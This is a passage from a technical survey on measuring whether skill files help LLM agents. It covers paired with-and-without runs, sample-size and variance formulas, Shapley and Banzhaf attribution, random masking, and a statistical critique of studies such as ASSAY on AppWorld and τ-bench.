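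Like SkillMAS's running utility, this score measures task success when the skill is present, not the skill's effect on it. Three ordinary skills from that run, each for a different kind of spreadsheet work, have utilities of 0.43, 0.44 and 0.44. They may be equally good, or the score may mostly reflect how hard the tasks were.

SELM's strongest safeguard is a test of the whole library. After each batch of edits, the system runs the agent on a separate set of tasks and keeps the new library only if it scores higher than the old one. With Claude Opus 4.6 on a spreadsheet benchmark, SELM scored 56.5% with this test and 42.5% without it, slightly below the 44.3% the model reached with no skills. The test can reject a harmful batch of edits even if the model's votes are wrong, but it doesn't identify which edit was at fault. The system retires skills based on the two scores after the test, so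 it doesn't check those removals before they take effect. It also blocks the names of retired skills, so a useful skill retired by mistake can come back only if a model happens to write it again under another name.

*Hypothesis-Driven Skill Optimization for LLM Agents* (Shang and Yang, 2026) describes HDSO, a system that tests one skill at a time. A language model reads traces, proposes a skill, and states what the skill should change and what would prove that wrong. The agent then attempts the same tasks with and without the skill, in three rounds. The rounds use 4, 8 and 32 tasks of the kind the skill is for, plus some other tasks to detect harm elsewhere. In each round, the tasks that succeed only with the skill must outnumber those that succeed only without it, and the success rate must rise by at least 5 percentage points. The model also reviews the paired traces before the system admits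 a skill.

Each round is a weak test. If the agent has a 40% chance of success on every task, a skill with no effect passes any one round between 35% and 40% of the time. But its chance of passing all three is about 5%, before the tests for harm elsewhere and the final review.

Shang and Yang also tested HDSO with 20% of the success and failure results flipped at random while the system was finding and testing skills. On ALFWorld, the resulting library raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-8B, by 7.1 points, compared with 6.9 points when the feedback was correct. Random flips are a mild error for a paired test because they favour neither side, though they shrink a true difference of 10 points to 6 on average. A judge that consistently misjudged one kind of skill would do more harm.

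The cause of the gain is also unclear. With the faulty feedback, the agent opened a skill in only 28 of 420 test episodes, but the 7.1-point gain amounts to about 30 extra successes. Opening skills could not explain all of these, even if it had turned a failure into a success every time. The rest may be luck, since the standard error is about 3.4 points, or it may come from the short skill descriptions, which the agent saw without opening the skills.

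## Comparing runs with and without a skill

Running the same tasks with and without a skill shows both outcomes, whereas a single trace shows only one. If a test determines whether each attempt passed, the comparison doesn't need a judge. But an agent's results vary from run to run, so any difference in a small comparison may be due more to chance than to the skill.

### The procedure for one skill

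The operator should first choose the tasks, before seeing any results. They should include tasks the skill is meant for and others where the system might supply the skill anyway, since a skill that helps on the first kind can distract the agent on the second. The operator should leave out any task whose traces were used to write the skill.

Everything except the skill has to stay the same. *SkillBuffBench* fixes the model version, sampling settings, tools, prompt, test, and limits on steps, time and tokens, and resets the sandbox before every run. Runs with and without the skill should also alternate, because a provider may change a hosted model from one week to the next. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which describes an evaluation kit for small coding agents, ran its baseline in the same job queue as the versions under test.

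The agent should receive the skill as it would in normal use. If it usually sees a description and decides whether to open the skill, it should do the same in the test. The analysis should keep the runs in which the agent never opened the skill, because dropping them would remove attempts from only the with-skill side of the comparison.

Each task needs several runs in each condition, or arm. Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces*, ran every task five times with each kind of skill and five or ten times without. If $\bar Y_{1x}$ and $\bar Y_{0x}$ are the shares of runs that passed task $x$ with and without the skill, the estimated effect over $N$ tasks is

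$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(\bar Y_{1x} - \bar Y_{0x}\right).$$

To get a 95% interval, a program draws $N$ tasks at random from the list with replacement, keeps all the runs of each drawn task, and recalculates $\Delta$. It does this a few thousand times and reports the range of the middle 95% of the results. It draws whole tasks because five runs of one task give less information about other tasks than one run each of five tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same principle to an experiment with five tasks and three repeats, which it treats as five paired observations rather than fifteen. The test statistic was 2.41, below the 2.78 needed for significance.

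Tokens, time and money should also be compared task by task. A few very long runs can skew the average, so the median is worth reporting too. Side effects to count include new failures on unrelated tasks, unwanted files and unsafe actions.

Kang and colleagues' results give an idea of the precision this gives. On 514 customer- and employee-support tasks, with 2,570 runs per kind of skill, the best kind raised the pass rate by 3.8 percentage points (interval 1.5 to 6.1). On 480 professional tasks, the same kind raised it by 0.4 percentage points (interval −1.0 to 1.8). Many of the runs without skills were older than the others, so a change in the hosted model could account for part of either difference.

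### How many runs are enough

Suppose that an agent passes 50% of its attempts without a skill and 55% with it. The operator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the power of the test), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the skill has no effect. With independent runs, the number needed in each arm is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} = 1{,}570,$$

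where $p$ is the pass rate, here about 0.5, and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. A difference of 10 points needs about 390 runs per arm, and one of 20 points about 100. Testing 50 skills for a 5-point effect, even with one shared baseline, would take about 80,000 runs, which is why some designs test many skills at once.

Pairing by task can lower the number of runs needed. Results vary because some tasks are harder than others and because an agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. When both arms attempt the same tasks, the variation from task difficulty largely cancels. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, a small agent attempted 128 coding tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so its results varied on only 35. Variation within tasks was 34% of the variance that the formula for independent runs assumes. If that share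 applied here, 1,570 runs per arm would fall to about 530.

That saving is available if the skill has the same effect on every task, or if the operator cares only about the tasks in the test. A conclusion about other tasks has to allow for effects that differ between tasks. With $K$ runs per task in each arm, the variance of $\Delta$ is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{W_1 + W_0}{K}\right),$$

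where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true effects across tasks, and $W_1$ and $W_0$ are the average variances of a single run within a task, with and without the skill.

For example, suppose the agent without the skill has a 30% chance of success on half the tasks and 70% on the rest. Within each group, the skill raises the chance of success by 25 points on half the tasks and lowers it by 15 on the other half. The average effect is again 5 points, and $\sigma$ is 20 points.

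| Runs per task in each arm | Tasks needed | Total runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,311 | 1,311 |
| 5 | 363 | 1,815 |
| 20 | 185 | 3,700 |

The test needs at least 126 tasks, however many times each task is repeated. If tasks are plentiful, adding tasks is therefore better than adding repeats. Repeats are useful when tasks are scarce, or when the operator wants to know which tasks the skill helps on. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) also finds diminishing returns from extra runs of the same tasks, particularly when there are many tasks.

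For a fixed benchmark, the spread between complete runs gives a quick estimate of how many runs a comparison needs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, which means about nine complete runs per arm to detect a gain of 2 points and 36 to detect a gain of 1. Repeating only the baseline takes fewer runs and can serve as a screen. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran each baseline three times to measure ordinary variation, then ran most of its changes once and compared their effects with that variation. This works for large effects, provided the change doesn't make the agent more erratic.

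### More than 500 changes and the same pass rate

An agent's behaviour can change a lot while its pass rate stays the same, so Zhou, Liu and colleagues compared traces as well as results in *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (May 2026). They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on each of 49 software tasks, once with a skill and once without. A program divided each trace into phases such as implementation and debugging, matched steps with similar reasoning, and recorded 696 differences. They then used fixed rules to check those differences for five patterns. The counts below are calculated from the published averages, and one difference can count under several patterns.

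| Pattern | What happens with the skill | Classed as | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural scaffolding | The agent follows a step it would otherwise omit | Helpful | 11 |
| Edge-case prompting | The agent adds a check for a case the skill lists | Helpful | 186 |
| Redundant exploration | The agent does more work for the same result | Neutral | 42 |
| Surface anchoring | The agent copies text from the skill that doesn't fit the project | Harmful | 184 |
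| Concept bleed | The agent adds content that the task didn't ask for | Harmful | 99 |

That makes 522 cases, yet the average share of unit tests passed rose by only 0.3 points, and it did not change on 45 of the 49 tasks. A ceiling effect explains part of this. On 37 tasks, which account for 415 of the 522 cases, the agent already passed at least 90% of the tests without the skill. Its average on those tasks was 98%, so a skill could add at most about 2 points. On the ten tasks where the agent started between 50% and 90%, the pass rate rose by 3.6 points, but the whole gain came from three of those tasks.

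Two runs of the same task would differ even if neither used a skill. The small coding agent described above, for example, solved 35 of its 128 tasks in some runs and failed them in others, with the same setup each time. Zhou and colleagues conclude that skills "substantially reshape agent behavior", but they ran each condition once and did not compare two runs without the skill, so nobody knows how many of the 522 cases are ordinary variation. They list the single repetition as a limitation and call their comparison descriptive, not causal.

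The problem affects some patterns more than others. Surface anchoring is less likely to occur by chance because it requires a string of words from the skill to appear only in the run with the skill, although standard lines of code could still match. Redundant exploration requires little more than one run being longer than the other. A simple control, which is missing, would be to run the agent twice without the skill, treat one run as if it had the skill, and count the patterns.

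*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) includes a control of this kind. It measures six aspects of how coding agents work, such as the number of actions and the number of test runs, and repeatedly splits one agent's runs into two halves to compare them. At least one measure differed significantly in 30.5% of the splits, but three or more did so in only 0.8%. When different models with nearly equal success rates were compared, three or more measures differed in 96.7% of pairs. Traces can therefore reveal real differences in behaviour, and Zhou and colleagues may well be right that skills cause many of the differences they found, although their count doesn't measure how many.

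The harmful and helpful classes also do not match the results. On the only task where the pass rate fell, from 100% to 80%, the rules found no pattern. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the skill ended with an instruction to commit and document the work, and that the agent stopped there without further validation. That is a plausible guess from one pair, though the agent did run the test file before it finished. On the task with the largest gain, 18.2 points, 13 of the 16 cases were classed as harmful, although some of the copied text was correct error handling that the project needed.

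### Failures traced to skills

In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested directly for harm. They took tasks from two benchmarks and, for each original skill, added up to five public skills with similar descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the tasks with different skills and with none. A run counted as a candidate failure if it failed while a reference run of the same task passed. If both runs passed, it counted as a candidate increase in resource use when it took more tokens and more time than the reference run, and more than twice as much of at least one.

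This produced 665 candidates. The researchers removed duplicates, cases with weak evidence and cases where the test seemed too narrow, then agreed on 125 failures and 182 cost increases and assigned each a cause.

| Cause of failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent implemented a required element wrongly | 46 |
| The agent left out a required element | 36 |
| The agent put its work in the wrong place | 24 |
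| The software environment didn't match the one used for testing | 13 |
| The skill's procedure took too long | 4 |
| The skill didn't apply to the task | 2 |

One task was to calculate net exports as a percentage of GDP. The agent divided correctly but, unlike the reference run, did not multiply by 100. In another task, the skill's example included settings for document retrieval but none for the model, and the agent left out the model setting that the task required. Of the cost increases, 114 came from extra work, most often repeated testing, and 46 from longer prompts.

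These causes are useful to someone writing or repairing skills, but the evidence that the skills were responsible is weaker than the paper's word "confirmed" suggests. The researchers ruled out ordinary variation by reading the traces rather than repeating the runs. Even if a skill has no effect, chance alone can make up to a quarter of pairs fail with the skill and pass without it. Estimating the net harm would also require counting the pairs that passed with the skill and failed without it, which the dataset excludes by design.

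In 87 of the 125 failures, the reference run used a different skill. When a failure also appeared in a comparison with no skill, Dong and colleagues kept only the no-skill comparison, so in most of these 87 cases the agent probably failed without any skill too. These cases may show that one skill is worse than another, but they don't show that the agent would do better without a skill.

A few new runs could settle many of these cases. If five new runs with the skill all fail and five without it all pass, chance is an unlikely explanation. If the skill had no effect, all five failures would fall in the runs with the skill only once in 252 times. The new runs must not include the pair that raised the suspicion, because the researchers picked that pair for its result.

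Dong and colleagues also built SkillTriage, a tool that uses GPT-5.5 to identify the cause of a failure or cost increase from a pair of traces. It matched the human label for 111 of the 125 failures and 132 of the 182 cost increases. Always choosing the most common cause would have matched 46 failures and 67 cost increases. But people had already attributed the harm in every test pair to a skill, so the results measure how well the tool identifies the type of harm, not whether it can detect that a skill did harm.

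### Labels from matched traces

Jiang and colleagues compared traces in groups of three. In each group, one agent had no help, one had cleaned-up notes from earlier attempts at the task, and one had a skill distilled from those notes. Over 528 groups, agents succeeded 59.1% of the time with no help, 55.9% with the notes and 61.9% with the skill. The skill's advantage over no help was 2.8 percentage points, with an interval from −2.3 to +8.0.

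Even that wide interval is probably too narrow, because the analysis resampled the 528 groups as if they were independent. The groups cover 88 tasks under six settings, and the rule for selecting runs implies that all six groups for a task share the same run without help.

The average also combines good and bad skills, because the six settings ranged from skills built on five successful attempts to skills built on five failures. The traces came from a larger experiment with five runs per task. In that experiment, Codex passed 59% of its attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0 without a skill, 75% with skills built on successes, and 52% with skills built on failures.

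The study used two kinds of labels. To develop its categories, it had a model read 240 single traces along with their outcomes. When the agent had a skill, the model had to label the skill "helps", "neutral" or "hurts". These are credit labels like HiSME's, and they share the weakness that the model never saw a run without the skill. A human reviewer confirmed that the model's descriptions of what happened matched the traces, but this did not test whether the skills had the stated effects.

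In the main stage, the judge read all three traces in a group, with their outcomes, and decided whether the skill had "fixed" or "regressed" the run, left it "unchanged", or had a "mixed" effect. Showing the judge an attempt without the skill is an improvement, but a single attempt can mislead. The instructions define a skill as counterproductive if the run with it went worse than the run without it, and a useless skill will often meet that definition by chance.

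The judge also sorted each run into one of twelve categories, and it appears to have given skills too much credit. It classed 325 of the runs with a skill as successes guided by the skill, and only one as a success the agent achieved unaided. Yet agents without a skill succeeded 312 times, only 15 fewer than agents with one. "Guided" may mean only that the agent followed the skill, but anyone who read it as "helpful" would greatly overestimate the skills' value. The judge also mistakenly classed about 55 of the successes without a skill as guided by one, perhaps because its prompt contained the skill's text alongside all three traces.

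### Blind comparison

Many tasks have no automatic test, so a judge must compare the outputs. A judge that knows which output came from the agent with the skill may favour it or look for faults in it. In a blind comparison, the judge sees the two outputs as A and B in random order and chooses the better one or declares a tie. Repeating the comparison with the order reversed guards against a preference for whichever comes first. The judge may still recognise the output made with the skill if the skill leaves an obvious mark, such as a standard template.

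Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* describes a tool that compares runs with and without a skill. The skill's author supplies test prompts and describes a good result. The tool runs each test in a clean context, so that nothing carries over between runs, and can record the pass rate, time and tokens. Separate agents then judge the outputs of two versions of a skill, or of a skill and no skill, without knowing which is which. Anthropic distinguishes skills that add an ability from skills that encode a team's way of working. For skills that encode a team's way of working, the judging agents need the team's criteria, because without them they may prefer an output that ignores the team's process.

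A blind judge can tell which output is better, but not whether the skill made it better. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for deciding which facts about a user a chatbot should remember, adds a separate auditor to check this. For each possible memory, a model writes three future requests: one where the memory should be useful, one where it is irrelevant, and one where using it could be a mistake. The chatbot answers each request with and without the memory. A blind judge compares the two answers, and the auditor, which is shown the memory and told which answer had access to it, decides whether the memory changed the answer. If it did not, the effect is neutral. If it did, the effect is helpful when the blind judge preferred the answer with the memory, harmful when it preferred the other, and neutral when the judge called a tie.

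ConMem matched users' own decisions about what to store in 75.2% of 1,079 cases. Storing everything would have matched 72.2%, and ConMem rejected only 118 of the 300 memories that users did not want. Still, having a separate blind judge and auditor seems valuable. Accuracy fell to 72.6% without the judge and to 55.1% without the auditor, presumably because chance differences between two answers then counted as effects of the memory.

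The auditor makes up for having only one pair of answers per request. Applied to skills, its rule would label an unused skill neutral even if the skill's description had distracted the agent. The operator can do without the auditor if there are enough repeated runs for chance differences to average out. With few runs, the auditor's verdict is a reasonable filter, as long as the operator also records the blind preference for pairs the auditor labels neutral.

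### NVIDIA's figures for its own skills

The largest published set of comparisons with and without skills comes from a company assessing its own products. NVIDIA used its open-source tool SkillEvaluator to test more than 300 of its skills with both Codex and Claude Code. These are the average scores out of 100 as of August 12, 2026:

| | Without the skill | With the skill | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
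| Correctness | 46 | 87 | +41 |
| Effectiveness | 39 | 78 | +39 |
| Discoverability | 42 | 82 | +40 |
| Efficiency | 43 | 78 | +35 |
| Security | 97 | 98 | +1 |

Discoverability and efficiency depend partly on whether the agent finds the skill and reads it before acting. An agent without the skill cannot do this, so part of the gain on these two measures is built into how they are defined. Correctness is the most meaningful of the five measures. Its gain of 41 points is far larger than the 17 points that curated skills added to pass rates on *SkillsBench*, probably in part because SkillEvaluator generates its test cases from the skill itself. The result therefore applies to specialised requests that the skill was meant for, many of them about NVIDIA's own software, and an operator whose agents do other work should expect a smaller gain.

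NVIDIA ran 85% of the skills only once per task in each condition and reports no confidence intervals. This matters little for an average over thousands of runs but a lot for any single skill. The average gain per product ranged from about 2 to 46 points. In two examples, each from a single attempt, one skill cut token use by 77% and another more than doubled it.

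## Testing many skills at once by withholding them at random

Paired runs need a separate set of attempts for every skill, so a large library requires many attempts. They can also make two useful skills look useless if both do the same job, because withholding either one alone changes nothing.

### Two skills that do the same job

Suppose an agent passes 40% of its tasks with no skills. One skill tells it to read every page of a long list, and another contains code that does this. Either skill alone raises the pass rate to 70%, and having both adds nothing. The table compares this pair with two skills that work only together.

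| Skills supplied | Pass rate if they do the same job | Pass rate if they work only together |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 40% |
| A only | 70% | 40% |
| B only | 70% | 40% |
| Both | 70% | 70% |

Leave-one-out testing removes one skill at a time from the full library. It gives each duplicate an effect of zero, so an operator who deletes both because of this result loses 30 points. For the pair that works only together, it gives each skill an effect of 30 points, which adds up to twice the pair's real gain.

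*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in teams of agents. If every agent has an identical clone, removing one changes little because its clone can do the same work. In *What Is a Skill Worth?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this failure within a single spreadsheet skill, which they divided into units such as rules and scripts. Removing either of two matching units barely changed the score, but removing both clearly lowered it.

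### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, shares out the total gain. Imagine adding the skills to an empty library one at a time, in random order, and crediting each with the change in the pass rate when it arrives. A skill's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders. For $n$ skills, where $v(S)$ is the pass rate with the set of skills $S$, the value of skill $i$ is

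$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

With the two duplicates, whichever skill is added first gets 30 points and the other gets zero, so each has a value of 15. With the pair that works only together, the skill added second gets the 30 points, and each again has a value of 15. Shapley values always add up to the total gain, which is 30 points in both cases.

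The drawback is that an exact calculation needs the pass rate for all $2^n$ combinations, or about $10^{31}$ for a library of 103 skills. *SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculated exact values for the individual steps of three skills. A skill with 10 steps needed 1,024 versions and one with 11 steps needed 2,048. It ran each version on only three tasks, so a version's score could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

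Sampling some of the orders takes fewer runs than trying them all, but still takes many. Li and colleagues calculate that ten random orders of 50 units, with 40 tasks and two ways of removing a unit, would take 40,800 runs. They cut this more than tenfold by using only a few tasks for each order and by stopping once a partial skill scores about as well as the full one. *AgentSHAP* (2025) estimates Shapley values for an agent's tools, and needs 130 of the 256 possible combinations for eight tools. It scores an answer by its similarity to the one the agent gives with all its tools, not by whether it is correct. A tool that consistently leads the agent to wrong answers would therefore get a high value.

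The Shapley values do seem useful for editing. Li and colleagues deleted units in order of value, lowest first, and tested the result on separate tasks. Deleting by Shapley value preserved performance better than deleting by leave-one-out effect, by a language model's ratings or at random. Their other check, which compares the sum of the values with the skill's measured gain, is weaker for two reasons. Credits assigned by adding units one at a time, in any order, add up to the total gain by construction, and the leave-one-out sum is very uncertain. For the spreadsheet skill, the Shapley values added up to 47.9 points, close to the measured gain of 50, while the leave-one-out effects added up to −50, with an interval from −150 to +50.

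### Replaying part of a trace

Withholding a skill for a whole task doesn't show where in the task it mattered. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses a finer method, which restarts the attempt partway through. It keeps the trace up to a chosen step, then repeatedly has the same model choose that step again and lets the agent continue from there. The change in the failure rate measures how much the outcome depended on that step.

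Redoing one step also redoes every later one, which makes it hard to isolate that step's effect. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) constructs a four-step process in which only a retrieval and the tool call that acts on it affect the result. Redoing an irrelevant step before the retrieval changes the average result exactly as much as redoing the retrieval, because the retrieval is redone in both cases. If the later steps reuse their original random numbers, the irrelevant step's measured effect is exactly zero. But in about one run in ten, the retrieval's measured effect is also zero, because its direct effect and its effect through the tool call cancel out.

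The paired continuations described in Chenchen Zhang's survey avoid confusing a skill's effect with the effects of later steps, because the agent redoes those steps both with and without the skill. However, they miss any distraction the skill's description caused before the agent opened it. They also require restoring the environment, which Shah's demonstrations simplify by using simulated tools.

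### One set of runs for every skill

Random masking needs the fewest runs to test a whole library. Before each run, the system decides at random, and separately for each skill, whether to include it. If the probability is one half, about half the runs will include any given skill, and the difference in pass rate between those runs and the rest estimates the skill's effect. The other skills differ between the two groups only by chance, so they add noise but not bias. Because every run helps estimate the effect of every skill, random masking needs about 3,140 runs to reach the precision that required 80,000 paired runs for 50 skills.

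Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, analysed this estimator for a different problem, valuing examples in training data. When each item is withheld with probability one half, it estimates the Banzhaf value, which is the item's average effect over all combinations of the other items, weighted equally. They proved that the same simple comparison cannot give the Shapley value, however the combinations are drawn. They also proved that the Banzhaf value tolerates the most noise, in the worst case, before two items swap ranks, among a broad family of such measures.

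The Banzhaf and Shapley values are the same for two skills but differ when there are more duplicates. Suppose ten skills do the same job, and having any one of them adds 30 points. Each has a Shapley value of 3 points but a Banzhaf value of only 0.06, because a random subset almost always includes at least one of the other nine. Random masking can therefore make a large group of duplicates look useless, just as leave-one-out testing does. An operator should merge near-copies before the test or withhold them as a group.

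When there are only a few items, planned combinations are more efficient than random ones. *MemTrial* (Wu, Cai and Wang, 2026) tested which notes from past decisions helped an agent manage a portfolio. For each decision, the agent had four notes and wrote eight drafts, one for each combination of zero, two or four notes. Each note appeared in four drafts and each pair in two. This design separated a note's effect from any interaction between two other notes, but not from an interaction among all three of the others.

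### How ASSAY measures and edits a library

Wang and colleagues applied random masking to skill libraries in ASSAY, published in June 2026. The system starts with a finished library and 15 development tasks that were not used to write it. It draws 12 random masks, each including any given skill with probability 0.4, and runs all 15 tasks under every mask, for a total of 180 runs per model.

For skill $j$ and task $i$, the score is the difference between two pass rates:

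$$C_{ji} = \frac{1}{n_j^+}\sum_{k:\, j \text{ in}} o_{ki} \;-\; \frac{1}{n_j^-}\sum_{k:\, j \text{ out}} o_{ki},$$

where $o_{ki}$ is 1 if the agent passed task $i$ under mask $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $n_j^+$ and $n_j^-$ are the numbers of masks with and without the skill. A pass-or-fail result has a variance of at most 1/4, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(C_{ji}) \le \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{n_j^+} + \frac{1}{n_j^-}\right).$$

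For a typical skill, which appears in five of the 12 masks, this gives a standard deviation of up to 0.29. Wang and colleagues state 0.29 as the overall maximum, but the maximum is higher for skills that appear in fewer masks. In a library of 103 skills, about nine would appear in two masks or fewer, where the maximum is at least 0.39.

Twelve masks are very few for 103 skills. On average, about two pairs of skills will be included in exactly the same masks, and no analysis can tell the two skills in such a pair apart. *ContextCite* (2024), which estimates how much each sentence in a prompt contributed to a model's answer, used 32 masks for 98 sentences in one example. It could use so few because it assumes that only a few sentences matter, and because it measures the probability of the answer, which carries more information than a pass or a fail.

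ASSAY uses the scores to edit the library in three steps:

- **Split.** If a skill's highest and lowest task scores differ by at least 0.40, a language model rewrites it as two skills with different conditions. The system considers up to 15 such skills and keeps a rewrite only if the pass rate on the development tasks does not fall.
- **Retire.** The system removes a skill if its average score is between −0.10 and +0.10.
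- **Merge.** Among skills with nearly the same text, the system keeps the one with the highest average score.

In one split, a rule to read every page of a list became two rules, one to do so when browsing or comparing items and one not to when buying a specific item. The second rule conflicts with a template that Wang and colleagues had added to the library, under which the agent should always read every page.

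Judging by the published figures, the system must have retired far fewer skills than its retirement rule implies. About 100 of GPT-5.1's 103 skills had average scores within the limits for removal, yet the library still had about 104 skills when the system began suppressing them for individual tasks.

The final step takes place at the start of each new task. ASSAY finds the eight development tasks with the most similar instructions and predicts each skill's effect as a weighted average of its scores on them:

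$$\hat C_j(t) = \sum_i w_i(t)\, C_{ji}.$$

It withholds the skill if the prediction is below −0.10, but supplies the full library if fewer than 30 skills would remain. The prediction is only partly specific to the task, because it uses eight of only 15 development tasks and weights them fairly evenly. A development task with a similarity of 0.6 counts only about 1.6 times as much as one at 0.5.

### Results on AppWorld and τ-bench

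Wang and colleagues tested seven models on AppWorld's simulated apps, and all seven did better with ASSAY than with no library. The table shows success rates for three of them on the harder set of 417 tasks. ACE is the playbook system that records how often a language model has tagged each entry as helpful or harmful.

| Model | No library | Library built by ACE | Full ASSAY method |
|---|---|---|---|
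| GPT-5.1 | 52.5% | 49.9% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.0% | 63.1% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.1% | not tested | 85.4% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that the ACE library made GPT-5.1 worse. The fall of 2.6 points amounts to 11 tasks, which is less than one standard error if the runs are independent, so it could be chance. The rise to 66.4% is much too large to be chance. But the breakdown by difficulty contains an error, because it gives GPT-5.1 success rates of 88.9%, 68.7% and 71.3% on the three levels, all higher than the overall rate. The three rates are consistent with the overall rate if the last one is 56.4%.

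Wang and colleagues describe the comparison with ACE as a change of curation only, but they also added five hand-written templates to each library. These cover reading every page of a list, checking data before acting on it, checking an answer before submitting it, logging in, and identifying the same person across apps. They drew on AppWorld's documentation and on failures in the training tasks, and ASSAY never edits or withholds the templates. On the easier set of 168 tasks, GPT-5.1's success rate rose as follows:

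| Configuration | Success rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| No library | 61.9% | |
| With templates | 67.9% | +6.0 |
| With the edited library | 69.9% | +2.0 |
| With skills suppressed for each task | 77.4% | +7.5 |

Suppressing skills for each task made the largest difference, equal to about 13 tasks, but the standard error is nearly 5 points if the runs are independent. As with HiSME's filter, withholding the same number of skills at random would be a useful control. The success rate with no library is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues' breakdowns of the same results by difficulty and by similarity to the development tasks both imply a rate of 65.5%, which would reduce the templates' contribution to 2.4 points and the total gain from 15.5 to 11.9. There is no such ablation for the harder set, so the templates' share of the gain there is unknown.

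On the 115 retail tasks of τ-bench, where the agent serves a simulated customer, GPT-4.1 rose from 68.0% to 73.9% and GPT-5.4 from 73.9% to 80.9%, while GPT-5.1 stayed at 62.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 73.0%. GPT-5.4 had the highest baseline of the four and gained 7 points, while GPT-5.1 had the lowest and gained nothing, which doesn't fit Wang and colleagues' suggestion that capable models benefit less from skills. They also suggest that GPT-5.1's skills came from AppWorld and transferred poorly, although elsewhere they describe building separate libraries from 500 τ-bench training tasks. With so few test tasks, the standard error of each change is about 6 points, so the differences between models may be due to chance.

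### Do nearly all skills help some tasks and hurt others?

The paper claims that over 90% of GPT-5.1's skills help on some tasks and hurt on others. Its evidence is that each of these skills has scores that vary by more than 0.40 across the 15 development tasks. But the scores are so noisy that they would usually vary by more than 0.40 even for a skill with no effect on any task.

If every score has a true value of zero and a standard deviation of 0.29, the highest and lowest of 15 scores will differ by about 1.0 on average. Tasks that the agent always passes or always fails add no noise, since their scores are zero. But even if only seven of the 15 tasks had uncertain results, the average difference would still be about 0.8, and about 98% of skills would have both positive and negative scores. Wang and colleagues describe two examples in detail. Scores for a rule about checking contacts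 before requesting payments range from −0.67 to +0.50, a difference of 1.17, and scores for a rule about checking the responses to repeated actions range from −0.23 to +0.71, a difference of 0.94.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem in an appendix. They calculate that chance alone would put nearly 100% of skills over the 0.40 threshold, and that a test on one skill and one task would detect a true 30-point effect only 38.5% of the time. They therefore rely on six other pieces of evidence. The last column compares each with the result expected if the scores were pure noise.

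| Evidence | Result | If the scores were pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| ASSAY withholds different skills for different tasks | 96% of the withheld skills vary by task | Also expected |
| Withheld skills have lower scores than the rest | Gap of 0.147 | Certain, because the rule selects low scores |
| A skill can have a positive average but a negative prediction for one task | +0.007 and −0.107 in one case | Also expected |
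| The two halves of a split skill score differently | 7 of 13 pairs differ by at least 0.05 | Also expected, because an average score has a standard error of up to about 0.07 |
| Scores keep their sign when the masks are resampled | 71% of positive and 70% of negative scores | About 75% |
| Withholding the best-scoring skills instead of the worst lowers success | −4.7 points | No difference on average |

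Wang and colleagues compare the figures for resampling with a chance level of 50%. That level is too low because resampling reuses the original 12 masks instead of drawing new ones. The new scores therefore cluster around the old ones and usually have the same sign even when there is no effect. The same problem affects their finding that 97.2% of decisions to withhold a skill were stable. Only 4.2% of those decisions passed a stricter test based on 95% intervals.

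Only the last piece of evidence tests the scores against new results, and it suggests that they contain some information about which skills are useful. But if the test used the easier set, the 4.7-point drop is about eight tasks, or roughly one standard error. Even a larger drop would not show that skills help some tasks and hurt others, because withholding skills that are useful everywhere would also lower success.

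These objections undermine the claim about 90% of skills, but not the overall gain on AppWorld, which comes from test tasks and doesn't depend on the scores being accurate. Some skills can help on one task and harm on another, as the order-lookup skill did in HiSME, but ASSAY's data cannot show how common this is. According to Wang and colleagues, 50 masks would detect a 30-point effect on a single task 98% of the time. With 15 tasks, that takes 750 runs. Testing all 1,545 combinations of skill and task at the usual 5% level would still produce about 77 false positives if no skill had any effect.

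Suppressing skills for each task also works only if an effect measured on one task carries over to another. Wu and colleagues tested a similar assumption by predicting each note's effect before a decision and comparing the prediction with the effect measured afterwards. On one benchmark, the notes had a detectable effect in only 2 to 4 of 56 months, about as many as expected by chance. On another, they had a detectable effect on about 85% of days, but effects from earlier days did not predict later ones. MemTrial therefore acts on its estimates only after they have predicted new cases better than chance, and otherwise stays close to a simple default portfolio. ASSAY could run a similar check by predicting effects on new tasks and then measuring them with a fresh set of masks.

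### Planning a random masking test

An operator should start with average effects, which take far fewer runs to estimate than effects on single tasks. Even for average effects, ASSAY's 180 runs give a standard error of up to 7 or 8 points, so they can reliably detect only effects of about 20 points or more. This threshold is somewhat lower if many tasks always pass or always fail. The retirement rule therefore cannot distinguish a useless skill from one that adds 10 points.

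Drawing a new mask for every run improves the estimates with almost no extra work. ASSAY used the same 12 masks for all 15 tasks, so a useless skill that shared most of its masks with a helpful one would get undeserved credit on every task. With 180 different masks, one per run, such coincidences largely average out.

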